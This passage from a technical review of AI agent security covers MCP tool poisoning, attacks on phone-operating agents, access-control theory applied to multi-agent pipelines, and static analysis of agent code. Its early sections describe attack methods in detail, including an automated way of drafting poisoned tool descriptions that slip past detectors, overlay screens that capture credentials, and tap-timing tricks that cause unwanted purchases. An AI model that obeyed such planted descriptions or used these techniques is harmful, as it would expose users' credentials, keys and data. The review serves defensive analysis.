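*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates a form of tool poisoning in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The attacker's server offers a tool that seems to do the same job as a legitimate one. Its description leads the agent to call a third tool, which is legitimate but has more powerful permissions. In the paper's example, a user asks to read a file and the agent instead overwrites a private key that controls access to the computer. Software that monitors only calls to suspicious tools would miss this attack.

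The attacker can see which tools the legitimate server offers, but not the user's requests or the internals of the agent's model. The poisoned description imitates the legitimate tool's description and adds the attacker's instruction. A language model drafts versions of the instruction, a second model acts as the victim on sample requests, and a third checks whether the description looks malicious. The first model uses their results to revise its drafts.

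Li and colleagues tested the method on 548 cases from MCPTox, a collection built from 45 real MCP servers and 353 real tools. The table compares the method's success rates with those of the collection's handwritten descriptions. The rates exclude invalid responses.

| Model | Handwritten | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.2% | 84.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8% | 78.4% |
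| GPT-4o mini | 54.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 9.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 20.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.3% | 7.4% |

The gain over handwritten attacks ranged from 36 percentage points to almost nothing. Qwen3-32B stood in for the victim while the descriptions were being written, yet several other models were easier to fool, so an attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model. Turning on reasoning made the Qwen3 models much more vulnerable, possibly because a model that reads descriptions more closely also follows the instructions in them more reliably. In some settings, detectors flagged as few as 0.3% of the poisoned tools.

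The success rates exclude another 16.2% of responses with GPT-4o mini, in which the agent called the poisoned tool directly. Li and colleagues count these as failed attacks because the tool was supposed to stay unused, but in a real system such a call would send the user's request to the attacker's server. The tested models are no longer current.

### Agents that operate phones

AI agents on phones face the original Android problem directly. They operate apps for the user by tapping and typing or by sending Android intents. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four unnamed commercial phone agents and five open-source ones in *From Assistants to Adversaries*.

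The commercial agents opened apps by package name, the identifier Android uses for an installed app. The researchers replaced WeChat, Google Maps and the phone's clock with forged apps that had the same package names, and all four agents could be led to open forgeries. The agents did not verify the apps' signatures, which would have revealed a different developer. An attacker would first have to get the forgery installed in place of the real app, which reduces the risk. Still, an explicit address can lead to the wrong recipient if nothing checks who holds it.

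Three of the open-source agents looked for an app's icon on the screen instead. Forged package names did not affect them, but apps with copied names and icons fooled each agent in 10 of 10 trials, even though their package names differed from those of the real apps. The copied icons fooled none of the commercial agents, so the kind of forgery that worked depended on how an agent found the app.

The commercial agents also used deeplinks, which open a particular page within an app. A malicious app registered the same link patterns as a food-delivery app and a navigation app, and could then receive the agents' links. These contained the user's food searches and, for navigation, home and work addresses. All four agents were vulnerable. This is ordinary intent hijacking, in which Android uses the link to match the request to an app.

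Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, found broadcast theft in agents fifteen years after Chin and colleagues described it in apps. Three of the five open-source agents they tested typed some text by broadcasting it to a keyboard app. Another app with no permissions listened for the same broadcast and captured the text in all 20 trials on each of the three agents. One agent sent all its text this way. The other two did so only for characters they couldn't type directly, such as those in non-Latin scripts, and the test included some of these. Agents should be able to prevent this the same way apps can, by naming the recipient or requiring it to hold a permission that other apps can't easily get.

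An agent may also open the right app and then type into the wrong one. In another attack by Zhang and colleagues, a malicious app with access to Android's accessibility functions waited for WeChat to open and covered it with a copy of its login screen. Being asked for a password again might have made a human suspicious, but all five agents entered the user's credentials in every trial.

In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) exploited the time an agent spends thinking between capturing the screen and acting on it, which was about 4 to 15 seconds for the six agents they tested. In one example, an agent decides to tap the "new note" button in a notes app that an attacker controls. Before the agent taps, the notes app brings up a shopping app whose purchase button is in the same place, so the agent buys something instead.

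An attacker's app can receive a tap meant for another app because Android delivers the tap to whatever is at that point on the screen, and the tested agents didn't check which app that was. The attacker's app needs no sensitive permissions, and single misdirected actions succeeded in 100% of the trials. The agents could also be led to approve confirmation dialogs when the attacker made the new screen seem consistent with the original task. Safety measures that make an agent think for longer also give the attacker more time. Checking which app is in front just before each tap would shorten the gap between reading the screen and tapping from seconds to a moment, but closing it completely would require Android to accept taps that specify their target app.

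### Which repairs carry over to agents?

Explicit addressing also works well in agent pipelines when a developer knows the recipients in advance. The customer-service company's software can allow the Orchestrator to message only the Reader, the Records agent and the Mailer. A stranger's agent then can't receive a task, however attractive its description. The software can also make the Mailer reject messages from anyone but the Orchestrator, which stops an outsider from spoofing a request. As on Android, this makes the system less flexible, because the pipeline can't use a new service until a developer adds it.

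A message or task can reach the wrong recipient if its address is ambiguous. For example, two MCP servers may offer tools with the same name, so the software needs to identify the server as well as the tool. Even when addresses are exact, the model may pick the wrong one of the permitted recipients.

Fixed recipients also don't stop the attack in *MCP-ITP* if the untrusted server's description remains in the context. The poisoned tool receives no message, so a rule about who may receive messages never applies to it. The developer has to keep unapproved descriptions out of the context. A server's operator could still publish a harmless description and replace it after approval. To prevent this, the software can store the version that the developer reviewed and reject later changes.

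A digital signature on a description shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. On Android, a developer can restrict a component to apps signed with the same key, which Chin and colleagues recommend as an effective way to limit access. A company could likewise restrict a channel to agents it has signed itself. For agents from outside, a signature helps against impersonation but doesn't show that the description is true. The attacker in *MCP-ITP* could sign the poisoned description with a valid key.

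Li and colleagues note that public marketplaces for MCP tools have no unified vetting. A registry, meaning a catalogue of approved tools or agents, could review each entry before listing it, refuse names that imitate existing ones, and remove a tool after complaints. But judging by the lowest detection rates in *MCP-ITP*, reviewers who rely on automated detectors would miss many poisoned descriptions, and even an accurate description gives little information about what a server does with the data it receives.

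None of these measures helps when the recipient is who it claims to be but can't be trusted. If a user makes a malicious browser the default, Android correctly delivers web pages to it. In the pipeline, a correctly addressed Mailer can still be a confused deputy, and the operator of the right translation server can keep a copy of every letter. In such cases the sender can only limit what it hands over. If the pipeline's software removes the customer's name and account number before sending the letter, a dishonest operator learns less from it.

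## How is the effective capability set computed?

Each attack described so far follows one route through a pipeline. To find an agent's effective capability set, an analyst has to find every route, including those that no attacker has tried. Operating-system researchers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether a user could ever obtain a particular right. No algorithm can answer that question for every system, but fast algorithms exist for restricted systems. An analyst can usually describe an agent pipeline as a restricted system of this kind.

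### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table called the access matrix. The table has a row for each subject, which is an active part of the system such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Every subject also has a column. The cell $P[s,o]$ lists the rights that subject $s$ has to object $o$. In the customer-service pipeline, the cell for the Records agent and the customer database would contain "read".

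Commands change the matrix. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then performs a fixed series of operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another subject read access:

$$\text{if } \textit{own} \in P[s,o], \text{ then enter } \textit{read} \text{ into } P[s',o]$$

A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a matrix cell that did not already contain it. A matrix is safe for a right if no series of commands can leak that right. Every act of sharing is a leak in this sense, so leaks are often harmless. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before testing it. A user about to share a file can then find out whether the remaining subjects could pass the right on.

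No algorithm can decide safety for every system. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. The symbol in a cell and the machine's current state become rights that a subject holds to itself. Each step of the machine becomes a command that replaces these rights, and when the machine runs off the used part of the tape, a command creates another subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks only if the machine eventually reaches that state. Deciding safety for every system would therefore require predicting whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

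Restricting the commands can help. In the table, "NP-complete" and "PSPACE-complete" problems have no known fast general algorithm. The second row comes from *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a Purdue University lecture on this work and its sequel.

| Restriction on commands | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No command deletes or destroys anything | No |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
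| Each command performs only one operation | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete if the commands are part of the input |

The last restriction rules out most agent frameworks, because a framework that creates a subagent and gives it tools performs at least two operations at once.

Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the 1976 proof for one-operation commands in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The proof assumed that an analyst could ignore commands that delete rights. But under the 1976 definition, deleting a right and entering it again in the same cell counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof, and the result stands. They also suggest a more intuitive definition, in which a leak occurs only if the cell lacked the right at the start. This definition suits agents better, since an administrator wants to know whether an agent can gain rights it didn't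 start with.

### The take-grant model

The general result does not settle whether a particular set of commands is easy to analyse. Researchers developed the take-grant model to study one such set. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes the model as a graph in which an arrow from $x$ to $y$ is labelled with the rights $x$ has over $y$. These include ordinary rights, such as reading, and two special ones, "take" and "grant". Only subjects can use the model's four rules for changing the graph.

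| Rule | What subject $x$ needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take | The take right to $y$, where $y$ has some right to $z$ | $x$ gets that right to $z$ |
| Grant | The grant right to $y$, and some right to $z$ | $y$ gets that right to $z$ |
| Create | Nothing | A new node appears, and $x$ gets any rights it chooses to it |
| Remove | Some right to $y$ | $x$ gives up that right |

Cooperating subjects can also move rights against the direction of an arrow. In one of Snyder's examples, $a$ has the grant right to $c$, and $c$ has a right to $b$ that $a$ wants. The two proceed as follows:

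1. $a$ creates an object $d$, with take and grant rights to it.
2. $a$ gives $c$ the grant right to $d$.
3. $c$ uses it to give $d$ the right to $b$.
4. $a$ takes the right to $b$ from $d$.

Among subjects, therefore, the direction of the arrows doesn't matter. If a graph contains only subjects, $p$ can obtain a right to $q$ exactly when some subject has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows links that subject to $p$. Passive objects such as files complicate the conditions, but an algorithm can still check them in time proportional to the size of the graph.

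Snyder also calculated how many subjects, which she calls conspirators, must act for a right to move. Each subject has an access set, which contains the subject and every node it can give rights to or take rights from without help. Two subjects can pass a right directly if their access sets share a suitable node, typically one where the first can put a right and the second can pick it up. The minimum number of conspirators equals the number of subjects on the shortest chain of such links.

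For example, suppose agent A can take rights from one folder. Agent B can put rights into that folder and take them from a second folder. Agent C can put rights into the second folder and has access to a secret file. A can get access to the file only if all three agents act, so the count is three. The count doesn't measure how likely each agent is to refuse.

Under Snyder's definition, a subject steals a right if it obtains the right without any original holder granting it to anyone. An original holder may still help in other ways, for instance because it "could be duped into participating", much like a confused deputy.

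### Information without rights

A subject can learn what is in a file without getting the right to read it. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, call this de facto acquisition, as opposed to de jure acquisition through a right. In their example, Baker can't read Charlie's file, but both can read and write to a shared mailbox. Baker asks Charlie to copy the file into the mailbox and reads the copy there.

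They add four rules for such transfers. In each, $x$ can learn what $z$ contains or knows by way of $y$.

| Rule | Condition | Who must be active |
|---|---|---|
| Post | $x$ can read $y$, and $z$ can write to $y$ | $x$ and $z$ |
| Pass | $y$ can write to $x$ and read $z$ | $y$ |
| Spy | $x$ can read $y$, and $y$ can read $z$ | $x$ and $y$ |
| Find | $y$ can write to $x$, and $z$ can write to $y$ | $y$ and $z$ |

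Bishop and Snyder proved that information can reach $p$ from $q$ by these rules only if $p$ can read $q$ directly or a suitable chain of read and write rights connects them. No such chain has two passive objects in a row, because a file can't copy itself into another file. Checking for such a chain also takes linear time.

The pass rule is enough to trace customer data through the customer-service pipeline. The Records agent can read the database and write to the Orchestrator, so the Orchestrator can learn the data. The Orchestrator can write to the Mailer, which can write to a stranger, so the stranger can learn the data too if every agent along the way cooperates.

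This test flags every pipeline in which customer data can reach the Mailer, even if no outsider can influence any of the agents. An analyst worried about prompt injection needs a narrower test that checks whether the data and a hostile instruction can reach the same agent. That check requires a rule with two conditions, which a chain of single steps can't express.

### Which creation rules keep the question decidable?

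The Turing machine proof depends on creating an unlimited number of subjects. The take-grant model also allows unlimited creation, but Bishop notes in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that the test still takes linear time in the size of the starting graph. As in Miller's model, access spreads only along existing connections, so creating nodes can't join separate parts of the graph.

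In agent frameworks that use the copy, intersection or named-subset rule, a child never has a permission that its parent lacked. If the child can also exchange messages only with its parent or with agents that the parent can message, the parent could have done anything the child does. An analyst can therefore treat any number of such children as part of the parent.

Configured sets lack this guarantee, but if developers define a fixed list of roles, the analyst can add one agent to the map for each role the pipeline could create, with every connection that any agent in that role could have. The calculation depends only on whether a fact is present, so a second Reader with the same tools and channels doesn't change the result. This method can overstate the danger. If a framework creates a separate Records agent for each customer and keeps them apart, combining them into one agent makes it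 look as if one customer's data could reach another's agent.

A 1988 paper by Sandhu, on the reading list *The safety problem in access control*, analyses "acyclic attenuating schemes", an intermediate class of systems for which safety is decidable. In these systems, different types of subject can't create one another in a circle, and a subject that creates another of its own type can't give it more rights than it has. For example, if Orchestrators in an agent pipeline can create Readers, Readers can't create Orchestrators.

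The question becomes difficult again if an orchestrator can create roles while the pipeline runs, give them tools it doesn't have itself, and decide which of the new agents may message each other. The analyst can still get an answer by assuming that a new agent may have every tool and channel the framework offers, but almost any pipeline would then fail the analysis.

### Closure over rules with several conditions

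Once the analyst has a fixed list of agents and channels, the rest of the calculation is a closure. Let $V$ be a set of facts, such as "the Mailer has the customer's file". A rule $(S,t)$ means that if every fact in the set $S$ holds, then $t$ holds too. The facts in $S$ are the rule's premises. Given a starting set $A$, the closure $\text{cl}(A)$ is the smallest set that contains $A$ and satisfies every rule. An analyst can find it in rounds:

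$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \{\,t : (S,t) \text{ is a rule and } S \subseteq C_i\,\}$$

The calculation ends when a round adds no new facts. Rules never remove facts, so this happens after at most as many rounds as there are facts.

Checking every rule in every round would waste time. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, applies a faster method to AI agents and their tools:

1. For each fact, list the rules that have it as a premise. Give each rule a counter set to its number of premises.
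2. Put the starting facts in a queue and mark them as reached.
3. Take a fact from the queue and subtract one from the counter of every rule on its list.
4. If a counter falls to zero, mark that rule's conclusion as reached. If the conclusion is new, add it to the queue.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty.

With $n$ facts, $m$ rules and at most $k$ premises per rule, the algorithm runs in $O(n + mk)$ time, because each fact enters the queue at most once and each counter falls at most $k$ times. This is fast enough for very large pipelines. If 1,000 agents can all message each other, there are 999,000 one-way channels. With two rules per channel, there are about two million rules, which an ordinary computer can process in seconds.

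### The four-agent pipeline

Two kinds of fact are enough for the customer-service pipeline. An agent is "steered" if a stranger's text may control what it does, and it "knows the secret" if it may have a customer's file. For every channel from agent $a$ to agent $b$, there are two rules:

$$\text{steered}(a) \Rightarrow \text{steered}(b), \qquad \text{knows}(a) \Rightarrow \text{knows}(b)$$

For every agent $a$ that can send data outside the company, there is one more:

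$$\text{steered}(a) \wedge \text{knows}(a) \Rightarrow \text{leak}$$

The last rule combines the three elements of Willison's trifecta at one agent. The Orchestrator exchanges messages with each of the other three agents, so there are six one-way channels and 12 rules for them. If only the Mailer can send data out, there are nine facts and 13 rules in total, so $n = 9$, $m = 13$ and $k = 2$.

At the start, the Reader is steered, because it reads strangers' mail, and the Records agent knows the secret.

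| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| Start | Reader steered; Records agent knows the secret |
| 1 | Orchestrator steered; Orchestrator knows the secret |
| 2 | Records agent and Mailer steered; Reader and Mailer know the secret |
| 3 | Leak |

If the developer removes the channel from the Reader to the Orchestrator, the secret still spreads to every agent, but only the Reader is steered. The Mailer therefore never meets both conditions. This prevents the leak, but the Reader can no longer report what it has read.

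If the Reader can also send data out, for example by including it in the address of a web page it requests, a leak follows in round 3 without the Mailer. This is because the Reader is steered from the start and receives the secret from the Orchestrator in round 2. The table shows the outcome of removing each channel in turn.

| Channel removed | Leak if only the Mailer can send data out | Leak if the Reader can too |
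|---|---|---|
| Reader to Orchestrator | No | Yes |
| Records agent to Orchestrator | No | No |
| Orchestrator to Mailer | No | Yes |
| Orchestrator to Reader | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator to Records agent | Yes | Yes |
| Mailer to Orchestrator | Yes | Yes |

Only the channel from the Records agent to the Orchestrator is decisive in both cases. The pipeline needs it to answer questions about customers, so a developer would probably prefer to restrict what it carries rather than remove it.

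The same rules give the effective capability set of a single agent. To find what the Reader can cause, the analyst starts with only the Reader steered, finds every agent that becomes steered, and collects their permissions. To find what the Reader can learn, the analyst collects the data of every agent connected to it by a chain of channels leading to the Reader. In this pipeline, both searches reach all four agents, so the Reader's set includes reading the database and sending email. The other three agents' sets also include both capabilities. In any pipeline where every agent can reach every other through two-way channels, all the agents have the same effective capability set.

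### When two safe parts are unsafe together

Spera's main theorem concerns the combination of parts that are each safe. Let $F$ be a set of forbidden facts. A set $A$ is safe if $\text{cl}(A)$ contains nothing from $F$. The theorem states that safe sets are not closed under union, so two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one. The proof needs only three facts and one rule:

$$u_1 \wedge u_2 \Rightarrow f$$

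If $f$ is forbidden, $\{u_1\}$ and $\{u_2\}$ are each safe, but $\{u_1, u_2\}$ is not. In the pipeline, for example, a steered Reader causes no leak if no agent knows the secret, and a Records agent that knows the secret causes no leak if no agent is steered.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have spent decades studying how privileges combine. The theorem is valuable for its application to agents. A company that tests each agent separately and then connects them has no guarantee about the combined system, however thorough the tests were.

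Spera also gives a criterion for groups of agents. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its facts is removed. If agents have the sets $A_1, \dots, A_n$, each of them safe, then the group is unsafe exactly when

$$B \subseteq A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_n$$

for some minimal unsafe set $B$. The four-agent pipeline with all its channels has 17 such sets. Sixteen of them pair one steered agent with one agent that knows the secret, and the other contains only the leak itself. The starting facts include one of the 16 pairs.

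The criterion is correct, but an analyst rarely needs it, because running the closure algorithm once on the group's combined facts gives the same answer almost immediately. Spera proposes computing all the minimal unsafe sets once and checking each new group against the list, but the list can be enormous. For example, if a leak requires 20 conditions, and each condition can hold from the start or follow from either of two other facts, the system has only 61 facts and 41 rules but about 3.5 billion minimal unsafe sets.

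#### How common are rules with several premises?

Spera examined 900 records of agents using several tools, taken from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. In 42.6% of them (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench), at least one step needed several earlier results together. In Spera's travel example, finding the best combined price requires the user's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

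These figures measure how often tools depend on each other, not how often permissions combine dangerously. The 900 records need not involve any security failure; working out the price of a trip, for example, is not a forbidden result. The figures show that a model with only single-premise rules would misrepresent many real tasks. For ToolBench, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of the records, with substantial agreement. Spera planned to repeat the study on two more collections but had not reported those results.

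#### The connection with Datalog

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), a companion paper, proves that these systems are equivalent to propositional Datalog. Datalog is a database query language in which a programmer writes rules of the form "if these facts hold, then this fact holds". In the propositional version, the rules contain no variables, so each channel needs its own rule. The closure of a set of facts is exactly what a Datalog program derives from them.

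The equivalence is useful because database researchers have worked on Datalog for decades, and existing software can compute the closure, update it when a developer adds or removes a channel, and record which starting facts led to each conclusion. In the pipeline, this record would trace the leak to the stranger's mail at the Reader and the customer's file at the Records agent. An administrator needs this information to decide what to change.

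The companion paper's account of the data is unreliable. It describes the 900 records as sessions from a telecommunications system with 12 capabilities, but the first paper took them from public collections. It also says that two safe sets had combined to produce a forbidden result whenever a simple planner started a step before all its requirements were met. The first paper defines these cases only as planning errors.

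### Claims that do not hold

Several of Spera's other theorems are wrong, and an analyst who relied on them could make poor decisions.

One theorem states that gains from adding facts are submodular, meaning that a fact adds no more to a large set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. Spera's own three-fact example refutes this. Let $g(B)$ be the number of facts in $\text{cl}(B)$. Then

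$$g(\{u_1\}) = 1, \qquad g(\{u_2\}) = 1, \qquad g(\{u_1,u_2\}) = 3$$

Adding $u_2$ to nothing gains one fact, but adding it to $u_1$ gains two. The combined gain is therefore three, while submodularity allows at most $1 + 1 = 2$. Spera uses the submodularity theorem to guarantee that choosing the most productive capability at each step gives a nearly optimal result, so that guarantee has no basis either. The main theorem is about capabilities that achieve more together than apart, which is the opposite of submodularity.

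Checking whether a given set $B$ is a minimal unsafe set takes $|B| + 1$ closures, each of which the algorithm computes quickly. The closure of $B$ shows whether $B$ is unsafe, and the other closures show whether removing any single member makes it safe. Removing more members can't make a safe set unsafe, so smaller subsets don't need checking. Spera also states, in both papers, that this problem is coNP-complete, but a problem that can be solved this quickly is coNP-complete only if P = NP.

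The related problem of preventing leaks by withdrawing as few grants as possible is NP-hard, because it is at least as hard as vertex cover. Vertex cover is the NP-hard problem of choosing as few points of a network as possible so that every line has at least one chosen end. To translate it into permissions, each point becomes a grant, and each line becomes a rule that the grants at its two ends together cause a leak. To stop every leak, an administrator must withdraw at least one grant for each line.

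For a small pipeline, a computer can try every combination. Some larger cases are also easy, such as when only one agent can send data out and the administrator wants to remove as few channels as possible. It is then enough to keep either hostile instructions or the secret away from that agent. Standard algorithms quickly find the smallest set of channels to cut for each option, and the administrator can choose the smaller set.

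Another error affects what Spera calls the safe audit surface, a report on the capabilities that a system can safely gain. The report includes a "near-miss frontier" of capabilities that are each the only missing premise of some rule. Spera wrongly claims in the first-step lemma that this frontier contains every capability that the system can safely add and can't already reach. Suppose the only rule is $u_1 \wedge u_2 \Rightarrow v$, nothing is forbidden, and the system starts with neither $u_1$ nor $u_2$. Adding $u_1$ is safe, but $u_1$ isn't on the frontier because $u_2$ is also missing. Spera's proof that the report is complete depends on this lemma. An administrator can't rely on the frontier to list every safe first step towards a new capability.

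The companion paper's example doesn't prove its claim that updating the audit surface can be faster than recomputing it by a margin that grows without limit. In the example, recomputing supposedly involves ranking a long list of facts by how much each would add. But all those facts are already in the closure, and Spera's definition excludes such facts from the ranking. Updating may still save time in practice.

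Finally, Spera states that two safe systems can become unsafe together only if some rule has several premises, and that this can't happen in a plain graph of single-premise rules. This is true if the rules stay the same when the systems are joined, because then

$$\text{cl}(A \cup B) = \text{cl}(A) \cup \text{cl}(B)$$

Joining two systems usually adds a channel between them. Suppose one company system lets an agent read customer files but cannot send data outside the company, while another sends everything it receives to an outside partner but has no confidential data. Neither system can leak customer files by itself. If a developer connects the first to the second, customer files can reach the partner, even though every rule has only one premise.

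Network security has a similar problem, called cascade vulnerability. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) examines whether an attacker can use the links between computers to pass data improperly, even though each computer has passed a security assessment. Links between agents can create the same kind of risk, so an analyst has to recompute the effective capability set whenever somebody adds a channel, even if no agent's permissions have changed.

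### Why the result is an upper bound

The closure includes everything that could happen if every agent obeyed every message and passed on everything it knew. Bishop similarly assumes that every possible transfer of information has occurred. In Miller's terms, the limit on how far steering and secrets can spread is a topological bound, because it depends only on who can communicate with whom.

If the closure contains no leak, no wording of an attack can produce one through the channels and permissions on the map. But a leak in the closure may never occur in practice. For instance, OMNI-LEAK's route to the mail server never worked when Claude Sonnet 4 ran all the agents. The number of rounds doesn't measure the danger, since an attack that needs three rounds may succeed more often than one that needs two.

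Some false alarms come from rules that are too simple. When the developer removes the channel from the Orchestrator to the Records agent, the calculation still predicts a leak, even though nobody can ask the Records agent for a file any more. An analyst could correct this by adding the premise that the secret leaves the Records agent only after the agent receives a request. Each such premise makes the result more precise but adds an assumption that has to be true. If the Records agent sends out a daily report without being asked, the corrected calculation would miss a real leak. An analyst should be equally cautious about deleting a channel from the calculation, and do so only where ordinary software, not a model's judgement, blocks it.

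The result is an upper bound only for the dangers that the rules describe. The rules in this example assume that an agent causes a leak only if someone has steered it. Ahad and colleagues' attack violates this assumption, because an employee's ordinary request leads the orchestrator to publish confidential data. To include such requests, the analyst can treat the Orchestrator as steered from the start. The leak then occurs even if the developer removes the channel from the Reader to the Orchestrator.

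The map must also be complete. If the analyst overlooks a folder that two agents can both write to, the closure may be too small. Whether an analyst can recover all the channels from a pipeline's code is a separate problem.

Tool lists can also be too coarse, as with the Claude Code subagent that kept Bash. In *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026), a coding agent listed its own tools and the kinds of effect each could produce. Removing the tools named for an effect often left it reachable through a command shell. This was one agent's description of a single session, but any broad tool raises the same problem. An analyst should therefore include the effects each tool makes possible in the starting facts. For instance, a Reader that has a shell with network access can send data out even if its list includes no mail tool.

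## Can the connections between agents be recovered from code?

The closure calculation starts from a map of agents and channels. A developer can draw this map by hand for four agents, but a larger pipeline may have dozens. Android researchers faced a similar problem with far more apps, so they wrote programs that analyze apps' code to find which components can send data to which others. Researchers have recently built similar programs for agents.

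### How Android analysers connect two apps

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Many static analysers use taint tracking, which marks sensitive or untrusted data where it enters the program (a source) and follows it to see whether it reaches an operation where using it could cause harm (a sink).

Bosu and colleagues give an example with two apps. App X reads the phone's device ID, puts it into an Android intent and addresses this to a component of app Y. The component takes out the ID and sends it in a text message. Each app contains only half of the leak. An analyser can find the whole leak in five steps:

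1. **Find the components.** The analyser lists each app's activities, services, receivers and providers, mostly from the manifest.
2. **Infer the values in each Android intent.** It works out from the code which recipient, action, category and data type the message can have when the app sends it.
3. **Match messages to recipients.** It compares these values with the other components' names and filters, using Android's own delivery rules.
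4. **Join the data-flow graphs.** A data-flow graph shows how values move through a program. For each match, the analyser connects the sender's graph to the recipient's.
5. **Search for a path.** It looks for a route from a source, such as reading the device ID, to a sink, such as sending a text message.

The second step is the hardest. App X's code contains the recipient's name as a fixed string, but other apps assemble an action name from pieces or pass a partly built Android intent through several functions. Five tools from 2013 to 2015 improved different parts of the process.

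| Tool | What it added |
|---|---|
| Epicc (2013) | A general method for step 2, which follows every change to an Android intent's fields through the app |
| DidFail (2014) | A division into two stages: a slow analysis of each app, done once, and a fast one that combines the results for any set of apps |
| Amandroid (2014) | One analysis that tracks which objects each variable can refer to, including across components |
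| IC3 (2015) | More complete values, with the fields of an Android intent kept in their possible combinations |
| IccTA (2015) | Rewriting the app so that sending a message becomes a direct call to the recipient, which an ordinary taint tracker can follow |

IC3 prevents some false links by tracking which actions and data types occur together. Suppose an app sends requests either to view an image or to send a text. An analyser that infers the action and the data type separately gets four combinations, including viewing a text and sending an image, which never occur.

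In a test on 1,200 apps, Epicc recovered complete values at over 93% of the places where the apps communicated. The remaining places cause disproportionate trouble, because an analyser designed not to miss any connections has to match a message with unknown values to every filter that might fit.

### Billions of pairs

Among $n$ apps there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so ten times as many apps make about a hundred times as many pairs. Bosu, Liu and colleagues, in *Android Collusive Data Leaks with Flow-sensitive DIALDroid Dataset*, report an analysis of 110,150 real-world apps, which form about six billion pairs. According to Southern Illinois University's *DIALDroid*, the study took 6,340 hours and found more than 20,000 pairs that leak data.

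That is about three and a half minutes per app. Checking every pair separately, at even one second each, would have taken more than 190 years. DIALDroid avoids this by analysing each app once and recording in a database where sensitive data can leave or enter the app. A query then finds pairs whose exit and entry points match. The 20,000 pairs come from static analysis, which shows where data could flow but not whether it did. Data can leak between a pair only if both apps are installed on the same phone.

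Researchers can also rule out some combinations of apps before the slow analysis. For example, an app that can read contacts can't leak them through an app that has no way to send data out. Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2017) use logical rules about permissions and communication to select suspicious sets of apps, and reserve taint tracking for those sets. Elish, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks*, compute a risk level for each pair of communicating apps, which helps an analyst decide which pairs to examine first.

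PRIMO (2016) ranks potential links between apps by how likely they are to be real. It computed 636 million potential links among 11,267 apps in half an hour, and its statistical model estimated that more than 95% of them had less than a 1% chance of being real. Setting those aside still leaves an analyst with about 31 million links. The ranking is also less reliable for security work, because an attacker may deliberately use a kind of link that is rare in ordinary apps.

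Later tests found both false and missed links. A 2018 study used ReproDroid, a framework for comparing Android taint trackers, to test six of them, including Amandroid, DidFail, IccTA and DIALDroid. Four fell short of some of their developers' claims about features and accuracy. The 2021 paper on RAICC noted that existing tools looked only for the usual ways of sending an Android intent and missed others, such as giving it to the system's alarm service for later delivery. Once RAICC modelled these routes, the number of links found in a set of malicious apps rose by 61.6%. Epicc's figure of 93% could not have revealed this problem, since it covers only the places where the tool was built to look.

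### Finding agents and channels in a program

*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies the Android approach to Python programs built with five agent frameworks. In its example, which uses OpenAI's Agents SDK, a research agent can search the web and hand the conversation to an operations agent, which has an email tool. Both agents use the same stored session.

An ordinary code analyser would see the list of tools and the list of permitted handoffs as arguments in a function call. It would not know that the framework later lets one agent start another because of them. AgentFlow has rules for 143 such constructs and translates each into a plain fact, for example that the research agent can transfer control to the operations agent. From these facts it builds three graphs over the same agents, tools, prompts and memory stores:

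- The component graph shows which prompt, model, tools and memory each agent has.
- The control-flow graph shows which agents and tools each agent can start, and which approval steps come first.
- The data-flow graph shows where information can travel.

The data-flow graph includes the shared session as a channel because one agent can write to it and the other can read it. A map of function calls would omit this channel because no single line of the program sends data from one agent to the other through it.

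AgentFlow then searches for prompts that can influence, directly or through other agents, an agent that can pass text to a sensitive tool. In the customer-service pipeline, such a search could follow a path from the Reader through the Orchestrator to the Mailer. The search as defined starts only from prompts, so an analyst would have to add tool results as sources to cover text planted in emails and web pages. The graph already contains the connections from tools back to agents. The search also counts a tool as reachable even when an approval step comes before it, which suits an upper bound but gives developers more reports to check.

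Wang and colleagues used AgentFlow to find risky paths in 238 of 5,399 programs. They checked 100 of its reports by hand and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities. In another 25, the path was real but AgentFlow had misclassified the tool at the end of it, for instance by treating a read-only database query as dangerous. The path was therefore real in 98 of the 100 reports.

They also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found nine missed risks. This doesn't measure recall, the share of all real risks that AgentFlow finds. If unreported agents greatly outnumber reported ones, the risks in 9% of them could outnumber all those AgentFlow found. The misses came mainly from developers' own wrappers around commands or tools, and from tools attached while the program runs.

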